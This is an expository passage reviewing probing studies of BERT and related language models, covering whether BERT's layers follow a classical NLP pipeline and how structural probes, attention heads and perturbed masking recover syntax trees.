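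The two statistics also disagree on BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and then coreference. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) compared both statistics with this order across the eight tasks. The expected layer, which is based on gains, followed the order closely, with a correlation of 0.933. The correlation for the centre of gravity, which is based on the mixing weights, was only 0.319 and could easily be due to chance with eight tasks ($p = 0.44$).

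Even the original study did not describe a strict sequence. Tenney, Das and Pavlick recorded what the probe at each layer predicted for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the predicted label for "toronto" changed from a place to an organisation (the team) between layers 3 and 7, but its semantic role, as the one that was "smoked", had settled by layer 2 or 3. In a strict pipeline, the entity label would have come first. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of an organisation, the predicted label changed from a date to an organisation at layers 4 to 5, and the predicted part of speech changed from common noun to proper noun at layers 3 to 5. Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that BERT can use higher-level information to revise low-level decisions. However, the probes made these predictions. BERT itself has no output for "organisation",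 so the changes show only that its vectors came to resemble those of other organisations.

### One layer at a time

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used the simpler design of training a separate linear probe on each layer. They tested several models, including BERT-base and BERT-large, on seventeen English tasks. No layer of BERT was best for every task, but the best layer was usually near the middle. This was true even for part-of-speech tagging and chunking (splitting a sentence into short phrases), which a pipeline would do near the start.

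The table gives some of their scores for BERT-base, out of 100. The last column applies the expected-layer formula to the same scores, counting any improvement over the best score of the layers below as a gain. This is only a rough substitute for cumulative probes, because it ignores what a probe could gain by combining layers.

| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Average layer of the gains |
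|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.99 | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 | 1.8 |
| Chunking | 69.86 | 92.64 (layer 7) | 89.38 | 2.4 |
| Type of syntactic dependency | 83.47 | 95.90 (layer 8) | 94.79 | 2.6 |
| Named entities | 53.50 | 82.71 (layer 9) | 80.64 | 2.7 |
| Type of semantic dependency | 80.35 | 93.18 (layer 8) | 90.10 | 3.1 |
| Coreference | 74.93 | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 | 4.7 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, five of the six tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, but the gains come in roughly the order of the pipeline, with tagging first and coreference last. By layer 2, the tagging probe scores 95.76 and has made 83% of its total improvement, and the next four layers add little more than a point. Tagging could therefore be assigned to layer 2, because most of the improvement has happened by then, or to layer 6, because the score is highest there.

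The coreference figure of 4.7 needs caution because the probe gained less than two points over the whole of BERT-base, and some of the gains behind the figure are as small as 0.04 points. BERT-large gives better evidence that coreference comes late. Its coreference score was 73.75 at layer 0 and only 75.93 at layer 17, then rose to 80.47 by layer 19 and peaked at 81.14 in layer 21. On the same type of news text, tagging peaked at layers 13 and 14, and chunking at layer 14.

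Scores also fall again near the top layers. In BERT-large, the chunking score dropped from 93.64 at layer 14 to 83.30 at layer 24. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretraining replaces general information in the fixed-size vectors with information about the pretraining task. They tested this only on three versions of ELMo, identical except for architecture, and found that the layers best suited to predicting words did worse on the probing tasks. Cumulative probes can't show such a decline, because a probe with access to layer 24 still has access to layer 14.

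Liu and colleagues also doubt that higher layers exist to encode higher-level meaning. They think it more likely that some semantic properties appear there because they happen to help predict words.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a conclusion closer to the pipeline in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* They reported surface features at the bottom of BERT, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. They had probed each layer of BERT-base with the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues, and these were the best layers:

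| Group | Task and best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, which word occurs 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of tree 6, top constituents 7, two neighbouring words swapped 9 |
| Semantic | Number of subject 6, number of object 7, tense 9, two clauses swapped 9, one noun or verb replaced 12 |

The surface tasks peak in the low layers. But four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, as do all three syntactic tasks. The fifth, which tests for a replaced word, peaks at the top. Niu and colleagues compared the best layers with the three-stage order using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and about 0 when they are unrelated. $\tau$ was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The peaks are also not sharp. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 points.

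The labels are debatable too. Many linguists would count whether a subject is singular or plural as grammar, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer who made this objection. If the two number tasks moved to the syntactic group, the remaining semantic tasks would peak at layers 9, 9 and 12, which is closer to the pattern Jawahar and colleagues described. So the disagreement about layers is partly about which tasks to call semantic. The choice of linguistic formalism can also change probing results.

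The contrast between word order and hierarchical structure has more support than the one between syntax and semantics. *Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) found that knowledge of linear word order decreases around layer 4 of BERT-base while knowledge of hierarchical structure increases, according to Rogers and colleagues. The probing tasks were to predict a word's position in the sentence, the main auxiliary verb and the subject. This fits the results of Jawahar and colleagues, where performance on surface tasks peaks at layers 3 and 4.

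### Long and short distances

Jawahar and colleagues also found that BERT needs deeper layers to track subject-verb agreement when the two words are far apart, even though the grammatical rule is the same at any distance. This raises a problem for the pipeline interpretation, since coreference links tend to span more text than part-of-speech tags do. The tasks may differ in depth because they involve different amounts of text.

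Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its earliest span to the end of its latest one, or as the length of the span if the task has only one. For example, labeling "editor" as the subject of "thanks" in "The editor of the papers thanks her assistants" has a context length of 4 because the two words are four positions apart. They repeated the cumulative probing on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, all but part-of-speech tagging, and sorted the test examples by context length.

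They reproduced the original findings, but as they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. At every context length they examined, the expected layer was lower for dependencies than for named entities. But dependencies would come out higher if all the dependency examples had a context length of 9 or more and all the entity examples had one of 3 to 5.

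This is Simpson's paradox, and it is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Let the expected layer for dependencies be 2 on short examples and 5 on long ones, and let it be 3 and 6 for entities. Dependencies are one layer lower in both groups. Now let 90% of the dependency examples be long and 90% of the entity examples be short. If both groups show the same total gain, the overall values are

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 6 = 3.3,$$

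and dependencies now seem to come later by 1.4 layers.

To remove the effect, Slobodkin and colleagues compared two tasks as if they had the same distribution of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $c$ for context length and the distribution of $t_1$ imposed on both, they computed what is called the natural direct effect:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(E_\Delta[l \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[l \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

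In the invented example, this gives a difference of 1 layer in favour of dependencies, whichever distribution one imposes. On the real tasks, the correction could shrink the difference between two tasks by 86% or make it more than 50 times as large, and it reversed the order of some pairs. Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by letting each task have any distribution of lengths.

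The 196 rankings are only about 4% of the 5,040 possible for seven tasks, and many of them require extreme datasets, so they weaken the case for the pipeline less than it may seem. Some pairs of tasks kept their order at all context lengths. It is also unclear whether a fair comparison should remove the effect of context length. If coreference usually involves longer distances than constituent labelling, BERT may well need more layers for typical cases of coreference, and an average over typical text correctly reflects this. But the result does show that a task's being resolved in later layers is not enough to conclude that it is resolved there because it is semantic. Slobodkin and colleagues dispute that interpretation but do not dispute the measurements behind it.

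### Weights, gains and random seeds

Another criticism is that the centre of gravity ignores the length of each layer's vectors. It is calculated from the mixing weights alone, but a layer's contribution is its weight multiplied by its vector, and vectors are longer in some layers than in others. Suppose a probe benefits equally from layers 2 and 10. If their vectors are equally long, the probe can give each layer a weight of 1/2, for a centre of gravity of 6. If the vectors in layer 10 are twice as long, that layer needs only half as much weight as layer 2 to produce the same mixture. The weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the centre of gravity falls to 4.7 although the layers still contribute equally. Fayyaz and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, argued that such differences in length make conclusions from mixing weights misleading, and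 they used minimum description length instead. The objection may explain why the centre of gravity follows the pipeline so poorly, but it does not apply to the expected layer.

The expected layer has a different weakness. It averages gains without regard to how they are spread across layers. If all 24 layers of BERT-large improved a score by the same small amount, the expected layer would be 12.5. A task whose gains came almost entirely from the first three layers would have a value below 3. The first task would look deeper, even though BERT would not perform it at any particular layer. Niu and colleagues believe this happened with coreference, proto-roles and relations, the last three tasks in the pipeline order. In the original data, the largest gain for every one of the eight tasks came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came in layer 1. The remaining gains are spread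 more evenly for the semantic tasks. A measure of how far each task's gains depart from an even spread correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did ($-0.869$).

An early peak is almost inevitable with edge probing. At layer 0, the vectors in a span contain nothing about the neighbouring words, and the probe receives only those vectors. Layer 1 is the first where self-attention can add context, so a probe for any task that needs context is likely to improve there. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured each layer's gain over the previous one and also found that the first layers contributed most. They compared a simpler syntactic task with a more complex one in each of two pairs, and the simpler task came first in only one pair.

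Gains can also be negative. Adding a layer never reduces the information available to a probe, but Niu and colleagues found frequent and substantial drops in score in the original results. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the drops to overfitting, where a probe fits distracting features in the new layer. Drops can push the expected layer below every layer where the score changed. For example, a gain of 0.30 at layer 1 followed by a loss of 0.05 at layer 4 gives an expected layer of $(0.30 - 0.20)/0.25 = 0.4$.

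Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, to see what a comparison of layers alone leaves out. In each layer, a small recurrent network gives every word in the sentence a weight, and the probe adds the weighted word vectors into one vector for that layer. It then weights the layer vectors, adds them together and passes the sum to a classifier. The layer weights can change from sentence to sentence, unlike those in the scalar mix. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten tasks Jawahar and colleagues had used, with 20 random seeds, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each.

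The layer weights were unstable. In the task about swapped words, the layer with the highest weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. Across all ten tasks, the deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. In one run, the average weights took about 15 rounds of training to settle. A study that trains one probe once and reports the best layer might therefore have reported a layer one or two away with another seed. Over all the runs, agreement with the order of surface, then syntax, then semantics was moderate ($\tau = 0.503$), but it almost disappeared without the surface tasks ($\tau = 0.134$).

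The word weights were much steadier. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe mostly picked out the same word at every layer, and the word made sense for the task, such as the verb for tense, the subject noun for the number of the subject, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on prepositions mainly in low layers (layer 3.19 on average), verbs around layer 5 and nouns above layer 7, although it was given no part-of-speech labels. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that information from a single level of the pipeline can be in different layers for different words.

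GridLoc still applies its layer weights to vectors of unequal length, so the objection to the scalar mix holds for them too. This matters less for the word weights, because we compare those across words in the same layer.

### How much of the pipeline is left

There is decent evidence for an average order. The expected layers follow the pipeline, Liu and colleagues' linear probes give a similar sequence of gains, and coreference improves late in BERT-large in a design very different from edge probing. Niu and colleagues avoided averaging layer numbers by ranking the 24 layers by gain for each task and measuring how strongly the gains decline with depth. The decline was strongest for parts of speech ($\tau = 0.659$) and weakest for relations (0.261). Across the eight tasks, the strength of the decline correlated with the pipeline order at $-0.793$, so their results also show some kind of order.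 They nevertheless call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best, since the same data would fit a BERT in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

Probing accuracy for surface properties such as sentence length peaks in lower layers than it does for syntax or semantics. But syntactic and semantic properties overlap so much across layers, and neighbouring layers differ so little, that "syntax is in the middle and semantics is at the top" describes BERT-base poorly.

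None of these studies shows that BERT works as a pipeline in which later steps take the results of earlier ones as input. Probes could detect semantic roles in higher layers than dependencies even if BERT did not use the dependencies to compute the roles. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the dependency information at a low layer and see whether the roles still appear higher up.

### Other models

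Some networks from the same period as BERT hold linguistic information in different layers. Liu and colleagues found that in the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first layer above the word vectors was the most useful for most tasks. In the original ELMo, for example, chunking scored 90.04 at layer 1 and 86.47 at layer 2. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with two other Transformers and found that linguistic knowledge was mostly in deeper layers in ELECTRA and in earlier layers in XLNet. The three models have different training objectives. ELECTRA, for example, learns to detect words that another network has replaced.

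*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reviews a 2024 study of Llama-2, a language model that reads only from left to right. In that study, vectors from around layers 6 to 8 of 32 were best at distinguishing between different meanings of a word. In encoder models such as BERT, the later layers are usually more informative about word meaning. The manual also describes a comparison by Skean and colleagues (2025) of left-to-right models, bidirectional models like BERT, and state-space models, which process text without self-attention. They found that the training objective determines whether the best representations cluster in the middle of the network or spread more evenly over its layers. They scored whole layers on general embedding benchmarks, so their results don't separate syntax from semantics.

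## Recovering syntax trees from vectors, attention and masked words

Edge probes receive the right pairs of words as input. Hewitt and Manning (2019) set a harder test in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asking whether one linear map can recover a sentence's whole dependency tree from BERT's vectors.

### Trees as distances

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The dog chased cats", "The" attaches to "dog", while "dog" and "cats" both attach to "chased", which gives these distances:

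| | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| dog | | 1 | 2 |
| chased | | | 1 |

The six numbers determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because joining the pairs at distance 1 reproduces it. If the distances between BERT's vectors matched these numbers, the vectors would contain the tree.

BERT's vectors also hold a lot of information that has nothing to do with syntax, so Hewitt and Manning measure distances after applying a matrix $B$, which can filter the rest out:

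$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

They compare the squared distance with the tree because it worked better in practice than the plain distance. There is also a geometric reason. Suppose three words attach to one verb, so that each is 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two. With plain distances, two of the words must be on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which leaves no place for the third. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the squares add up by Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, "chased" could be at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "The" to "cats" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the other five squared distances also match the tree.

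Training adjusts $B$ to bring the squared distances close to the tree distances $d_T$ in sentences that linguists have already parsed:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_{T^\ell}(w_i^\ell,w_j^\ell) - d_B(h_i^\ell,h_j^\ell)^2\right|.$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences and $|s^\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$. Dividing by $|s^\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating.

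Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained probe gives squared distances of 0.9 for dog–chased, 1.2 for The–dog, 1.3 for chased–cats, 1.7 for The–chased, 2.4 for dog–cats and 2.6 for The–cats. The errors add up to 1.7, and dividing by 16 gives a loss of about 0.11 if each pair counts once. To get a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to link the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping pairs already connected through other words. This picks dog–chased, The–dog and chased–cats, which is the correct tree.

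Hewitt and Manning report two metrics. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree, which is 100% here. The distance correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between true and predicted distances, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words. It covers every pair of words, including those far apart in the tree.

Another probe of the same kind is trained to estimate a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, as the squared length of $Bh$. Depth supplies the missing directions, since the deeper of two linked words attaches to the other. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences.

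### What the structural probe found

These are the results of the distance probe on news text from the Wall Street Journal:

| Source of the distances | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain that links each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, after a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 |
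| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The best layers are a little above the middle of BERT, as they were for several of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The best layer of BERT-large differs slightly between the two metrics.

The chain is a stronger baseline than it looks. It gets "The dog chased cats" entirely right, so that sentence cannot distinguish BERT from a rule that ignores the words. In "The editor of the papers thanks her assistants", it gets three of the seven links. The random recurrent layer scores higher still, and BERT-large's best layer scores 22.7 points higher than that. The context-free embeddings score low, which shows that this probe cannot learn to parse from word identity alone.

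For BERT-large, a square matrix $B$ has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. But accuracy stopped improving once $B$ mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, so the probe can recover the trees from a small part of the space. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 study that applied the method beyond English and used one matrix to recover tree distances from multilingual BERT in all the languages it covered.

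Hewitt and Manning call their hypothesis extremely strict because it requires the right distance for every pair of words. They expected a deep network trained on the same vectors to parse better. They tested a particular form of extractability, and the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which explains the work to a wider audience, describes the test similarly.

Distances also leave out the types of relation. "Dog" and "cats" are both one link from "chased", although one is the subject and the other the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a polar probe that adds this information. Its training objective also makes the difference vectors of linked words point the same way for links of the same type and at right angles for links of different types.

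### The same matrix with another objective

Does the score depend on BERT or on how the researcher trains $B$? Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the distance function and its parameters and changed only the loss. Their alternative comes from an older parsing method, the structured perceptron:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j) \;-\; \min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j).$$

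The first sum is the total length of the correct tree $t$, and the minimum is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the words. The loss is zero if the correct tree is the shortest one. With the invented distances above, the perceptron's loss would be zero, while the structural probe's would still be 0.11.

The perceptron therefore only has to place linked words closer together than unlinked ones. It could give every linked pair in "The dog chased cats" a value of 1 and every other pair a value of 2. This produces the right tree but treats The–cats and dog–cats as equally distant. Such ties lose more information about distance as sentences get longer, since 171 of the 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence have no direct link.

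Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the perceptron and the structural probe on multilingual BERT in nine languages. The perceptron had a higher UUAS in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. When they extracted a tree from each method's output and measured distances along that tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the perceptron's favour.

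A researcher would therefore conclude that the perceptron recovers more syntax from BERT if they reported only UUAS, and less if they reported only distance correlation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because it is better understood and they see no prior reason to prefer the newer metric. This is reasonable if the question is which words BERT's vectors link. But Hewitt and Manning claimed that the geometry matches the whole tree, and a method that only separates near from far does not test that claim. The 11.1-point gap also comes from the last layer of multilingual BERT and a different treebank, so it might be smaller or larger on the middle layers where Hewitt and Manning got their best scores.

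### Nonsense words

A probe trained on ordinary sentences can use meaning to predict syntax. It may learn that "dog" and "chased" probably belong together because dogs chase things, without any information about the sentence's structure. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove this help by training both probes on normal English and testing them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where invented words replace many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The replacements keep the grammatical endings, so "The dog chases cats" might become "The flemp throoks snerds", which has the same syntax tree.

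Every probe on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did worse on these sentences. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer on more data, and GPT-2 reads only from left to right. The perceptron's UUAS dropped by 15.4 points on average. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by distance correlation and compared its score with that of a "majority tree", made of the most common links in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this tree fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a chain.

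BERT's lead over the majority tree was already small on normal sentences, even though the majority tree doesn't depend on the words. One reason is that there are few possible trees when the edges have no direction or label. A five-word sentence has only $5^3 = 125$, and some are much more common than others. If the probe also had to predict directions and the 36 relation types, there would be more than a billion.

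Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences may use clues from meaning even if the vectors also contain enough purely grammatical information. Testing this would require training the probe on nonsense sentences too, and they did not have enough invented words for that. BERT's tokenizer also tends to split invented words into unusual pieces, which could make their vectors unlike those in the probe's training data. Even so, the perceptron on BERT still beat a baseline with static embeddings and word positions by 20.4 points. Previous scores therefore probably overstated how much syntax the probes recovered, but clues from meaning do not fully explain those scores.

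### Long links, deep links and interfering nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links the probes miss. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then checked whether each true link appeared in the predicted tree.

In natural text, the probe's accuracy fell as the linked words got farther apart in the sentence and as the link got deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, the probe was about as accurate as distances between the raw vectors, without a trained matrix. The probability the models assigned to a word made little difference to accuracy.

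Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences to control these factors. Adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthen a link without adding another noun. A separation of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance also mattered more than depth in nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", where the probes did better on the inner links. "Fox" and "protects" form the deepest subject-verb link but are next to each other, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine positions apart.

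In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People also make agreement errors when another noun interferes, but they don't normally misread sentences this simple. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT, whose vectors also draw on the words to the right.

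The Stanford NLP Group's explanation of the structural probe had given more encouraging examples. The probe on BERT-large kept a singular subject and its verb close together in all four sentences shown, even as more and more plural nouns separated them. But the predicted trees contained other errors, such as linking "the" to a verb, and the examples were illustrations rather than a systematic test.

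The average scores hide these errors because most links in ordinary text are short. Most links in the training text are also short, which may bias the probe towards linking neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention two other explanations. The models may store syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or they may not represent the structure of these sentences accurately. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) had already relaxed the restriction to linear maps.

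Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that their probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep links. The small effect of surprise seems compatible with the results on nonsense words, because an unexpected real word, unlike an invented one, still has a meaning that a probe can exploit.

### Reading trees from attention

All these probes learn from annotated trees. Millière describes a group of alternatives as parameter-free probing, because they analyse the model directly and add no trained parameters. The most obvious place to look is attention. Each layer of BERT contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. For a word $i$, a head gives word $j$ the weight

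$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^{\top} k_l)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are linear transformations of the two words' vectors. The weights from one word add up to 1. Perhaps, then, some heads give the most weight to the word's syntactic head. (Grammarians also call a syntactic head the "parent", which avoids confusion with attention heads.)

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 attention heads of BERT-base. They took the word that received the most attention as a head's prediction and tried both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word. The best head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word to the right. Some heads were very accurate for particular relations, however, such as one in layer 8 that links direct objects to their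 verbs.

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 attention heads each. This table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation. The offset rules always pick the word at the most successful fixed distance, for example two words to the left.

| Relation | BERT-base (Clark and colleagues) | Offset rule | BERT-large (Htut and colleagues) | RoBERTa-large | Offset rule |
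|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

The two studies used different treebanks, and Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of links, so scores can be compared exactly only within each study. In both studies, attention heads beat the offset rule by a wide margin for objects and determiners and by much less for adverbs.

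These methods require no training, but they do use labels to choose the best of many heads. This selection alone cannot explain the high scores, because the best heads of a BERT with random weights reached only 11% to 22% on the 15 relations that Htut and colleagues report. The offset rules are a harder baseline to beat than the random-weight BERT.

Predicted parents may not form a tree, since two words can each be predicted as the other's parent. Htut and colleagues therefore also computed a maximum spanning tree from each head's weights, starting from the correct root. These trees were only slightly better than a right-branching tree, even though the right-branching tree was not given the root. Htut and colleagues concluded that some BERT heads specialize in particular relations but none parses whole sentences.

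The change of method also reversed the ranking of the models. When each word chose its most attended word, RoBERTa had the lowest accuracy of the five trained models for 14 of the 15 relations. With spanning trees, it had the highest for the four relations that Htut and colleagues compared. They call the result surprising but don't explain it. Perhaps RoBERTa more often gives the correct link the second-highest weight. Choosing the top word always misses such a link, but a spanning tree may include it when the strongest link would form a loop. Whether RoBERTa's attention tracks syntax less well than BERT's therefore depends on how one reads the weights.

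If knowledge is divided among specialists, the scores of single heads will understate it. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe that combines all 144 heads. The probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right),$$

which has just 288 weights to learn. It found the correct parent 61% of the time. When they let the weights depend on static embeddings of the two words, accuracy rose to 77%. Without attention, static embeddings and the distance between the words gave 58%, and with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, the same word-sensitive probe reached only 30%. The 77% is close to the structural probe's 80% or so, and Clark and colleagues took this to mean that BERT's vectors contain not much more syntax than its attention. But their probe also predicted directions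 and drew on every layer, so the comparison is rough.

A high attention weight does not always have much effect, either. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to this marker would hardly alter BERT's output. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when the head's own function doesn't apply. For example, in the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker.

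### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, obtained trees from BERT's response to missing words. Their method needs no trained probe and does not inspect individual heads. The idea is that if one word matters a lot for predicting another, the two are probably connected. For a sentence of $T$ words, it works like this:

1. Mask word $x_i$, run BERT, and store the vector at that position, $H(x\setminus\{x_i\})_i$.
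2. Mask another word $x_j$ as well, run BERT again, and store the new vector at position $i$.
3. Compute the impact of $x_j$ on $x_i$, which is the distance between the two vectors:

$$f(x_i,x_j) = \lVert H(x\setminus\{x_i\})_i - H(x\setminus\{x_i,x_j\})_i\rVert.$$

4. Repeat this for every ordered pair, which gives a $T \times T$ impact matrix. If the tokenizer has split a word, mask all of its pieces together.
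5. Find the tree with the greatest total impact of parents on the words attached to them, starting from the correct root.

In "The dog chased cats", the procedure first masks "dog" and then also "chased". If the vector at the position of "dog" changes a lot, "chased" has a large impact on "dog" and is a good candidate for its parent. The impact of "dog" on "chased" is a separate number, because it is computed from the vectors at the position of "chased". The sentence needs ten runs, four with one mask and six with two, since each run with two masks is used to measure impact in both directions.

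For the last step, Wu and colleagues tried two algorithms. Eisner's algorithm allows only trees whose links do not cross, while the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm allows any tree. They also tried measuring impact by the change in the probability of the missing word instead of the change in its vector. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct parent, using BERT-base:

| Method | Short news sentences | 1,000 sentences from a multilingual treebank's English part |
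|---|---|---|
| Vector change, Eisner | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Probability change, Eisner | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Vector change, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Chain to the right | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The trees from the trained BERT are far better than those from a random one, so training made BERT's vectors respond to something related to syntax. But the best method is only 6.7 points better than the chain on the longer sentences, and the other two are worse than the chain. Wu and colleagues say that, measured this way, the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local.

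They also divided sentences into constituents by repeatedly splitting them where words on the same side affected each other strongly and words on opposite sides only weakly. On the standard news test set, this method reached an F1 score of 42.1, against 39.8 for a purely right-branching tree. It did better than the right-branching tree on noun phrases (44.6% against 25.0%) but worse on subordinate clauses (51.9% against 68.8%).

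### When BERT disagrees with the treebank

Some of the disagreement behind the 41.7% is about convention, so the figure does not show that BERT lacks most of English syntax. In "It closed on Sunday", Wu and colleagues' method made "on" the parent of "Sunday", but their treebank makes "Sunday" the parent of "on". Linguists have defended both analyses, and at least one established annotation scheme matches BERT's tree.

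Suppose the method also attaches "It" and "on" to "closed", while the treebank attaches "It" and "Sunday" to "closed". Then only one of the three attached words, "It", has the same parent in both trees. If direction doesn't matter, two of the three links are right, because both trees link "on" with "Sunday". A third metric, neutral edge direction, also accepts a word's grandparent in the treebank as its parent. By that metric all three are right, since "closed" is the grandparent of "on".

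The same thing happens on the multilingual treebank's English sentences. BERT's score rises from 41.7 to 52.1 when direction doesn't matter, and to 69.6 with neutral edge direction. A more lenient metric raises any score, but the chain's rises only from 35.0 to 39.9 and 41.2. BERT's lead grows from 6.7 points to 28.4, so many of its apparent errors are close to the annotated answer, unlike the chain's. Clark and colleagues found a similar case in attention, where one head consistently linked possessives through the "'s", while the treebank linked them through the noun before it.

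Other disagreements may come from the method. Masking "chased" can change the prediction of "dog" because of meaning, word order or grammar, and the impact matrix combines all three. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their scores as a lower bound, since a better way of extracting trees might recover more syntax. Results on attention support this, because combining the heads gave much higher accuracy than any single head.

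Wu and colleagues go further and say that BERT has learned its own syntax, but the evidence for that is weaker. If every disagreement with the treebank counted as BERT's own syntax, no result could count against the claim. They tried to test it by giving the trees to a separate network that classifies opinions in reviews. With BERT's trees, the network was 75.99% accurate on laptop reviews and 81.21% on restaurant reviews, compared with 76.08% and 80.98% with trees from a conventional parser. But it also reached 75.23% and 81.12% with only the positions of the words, so these results hardly show which trees are better.

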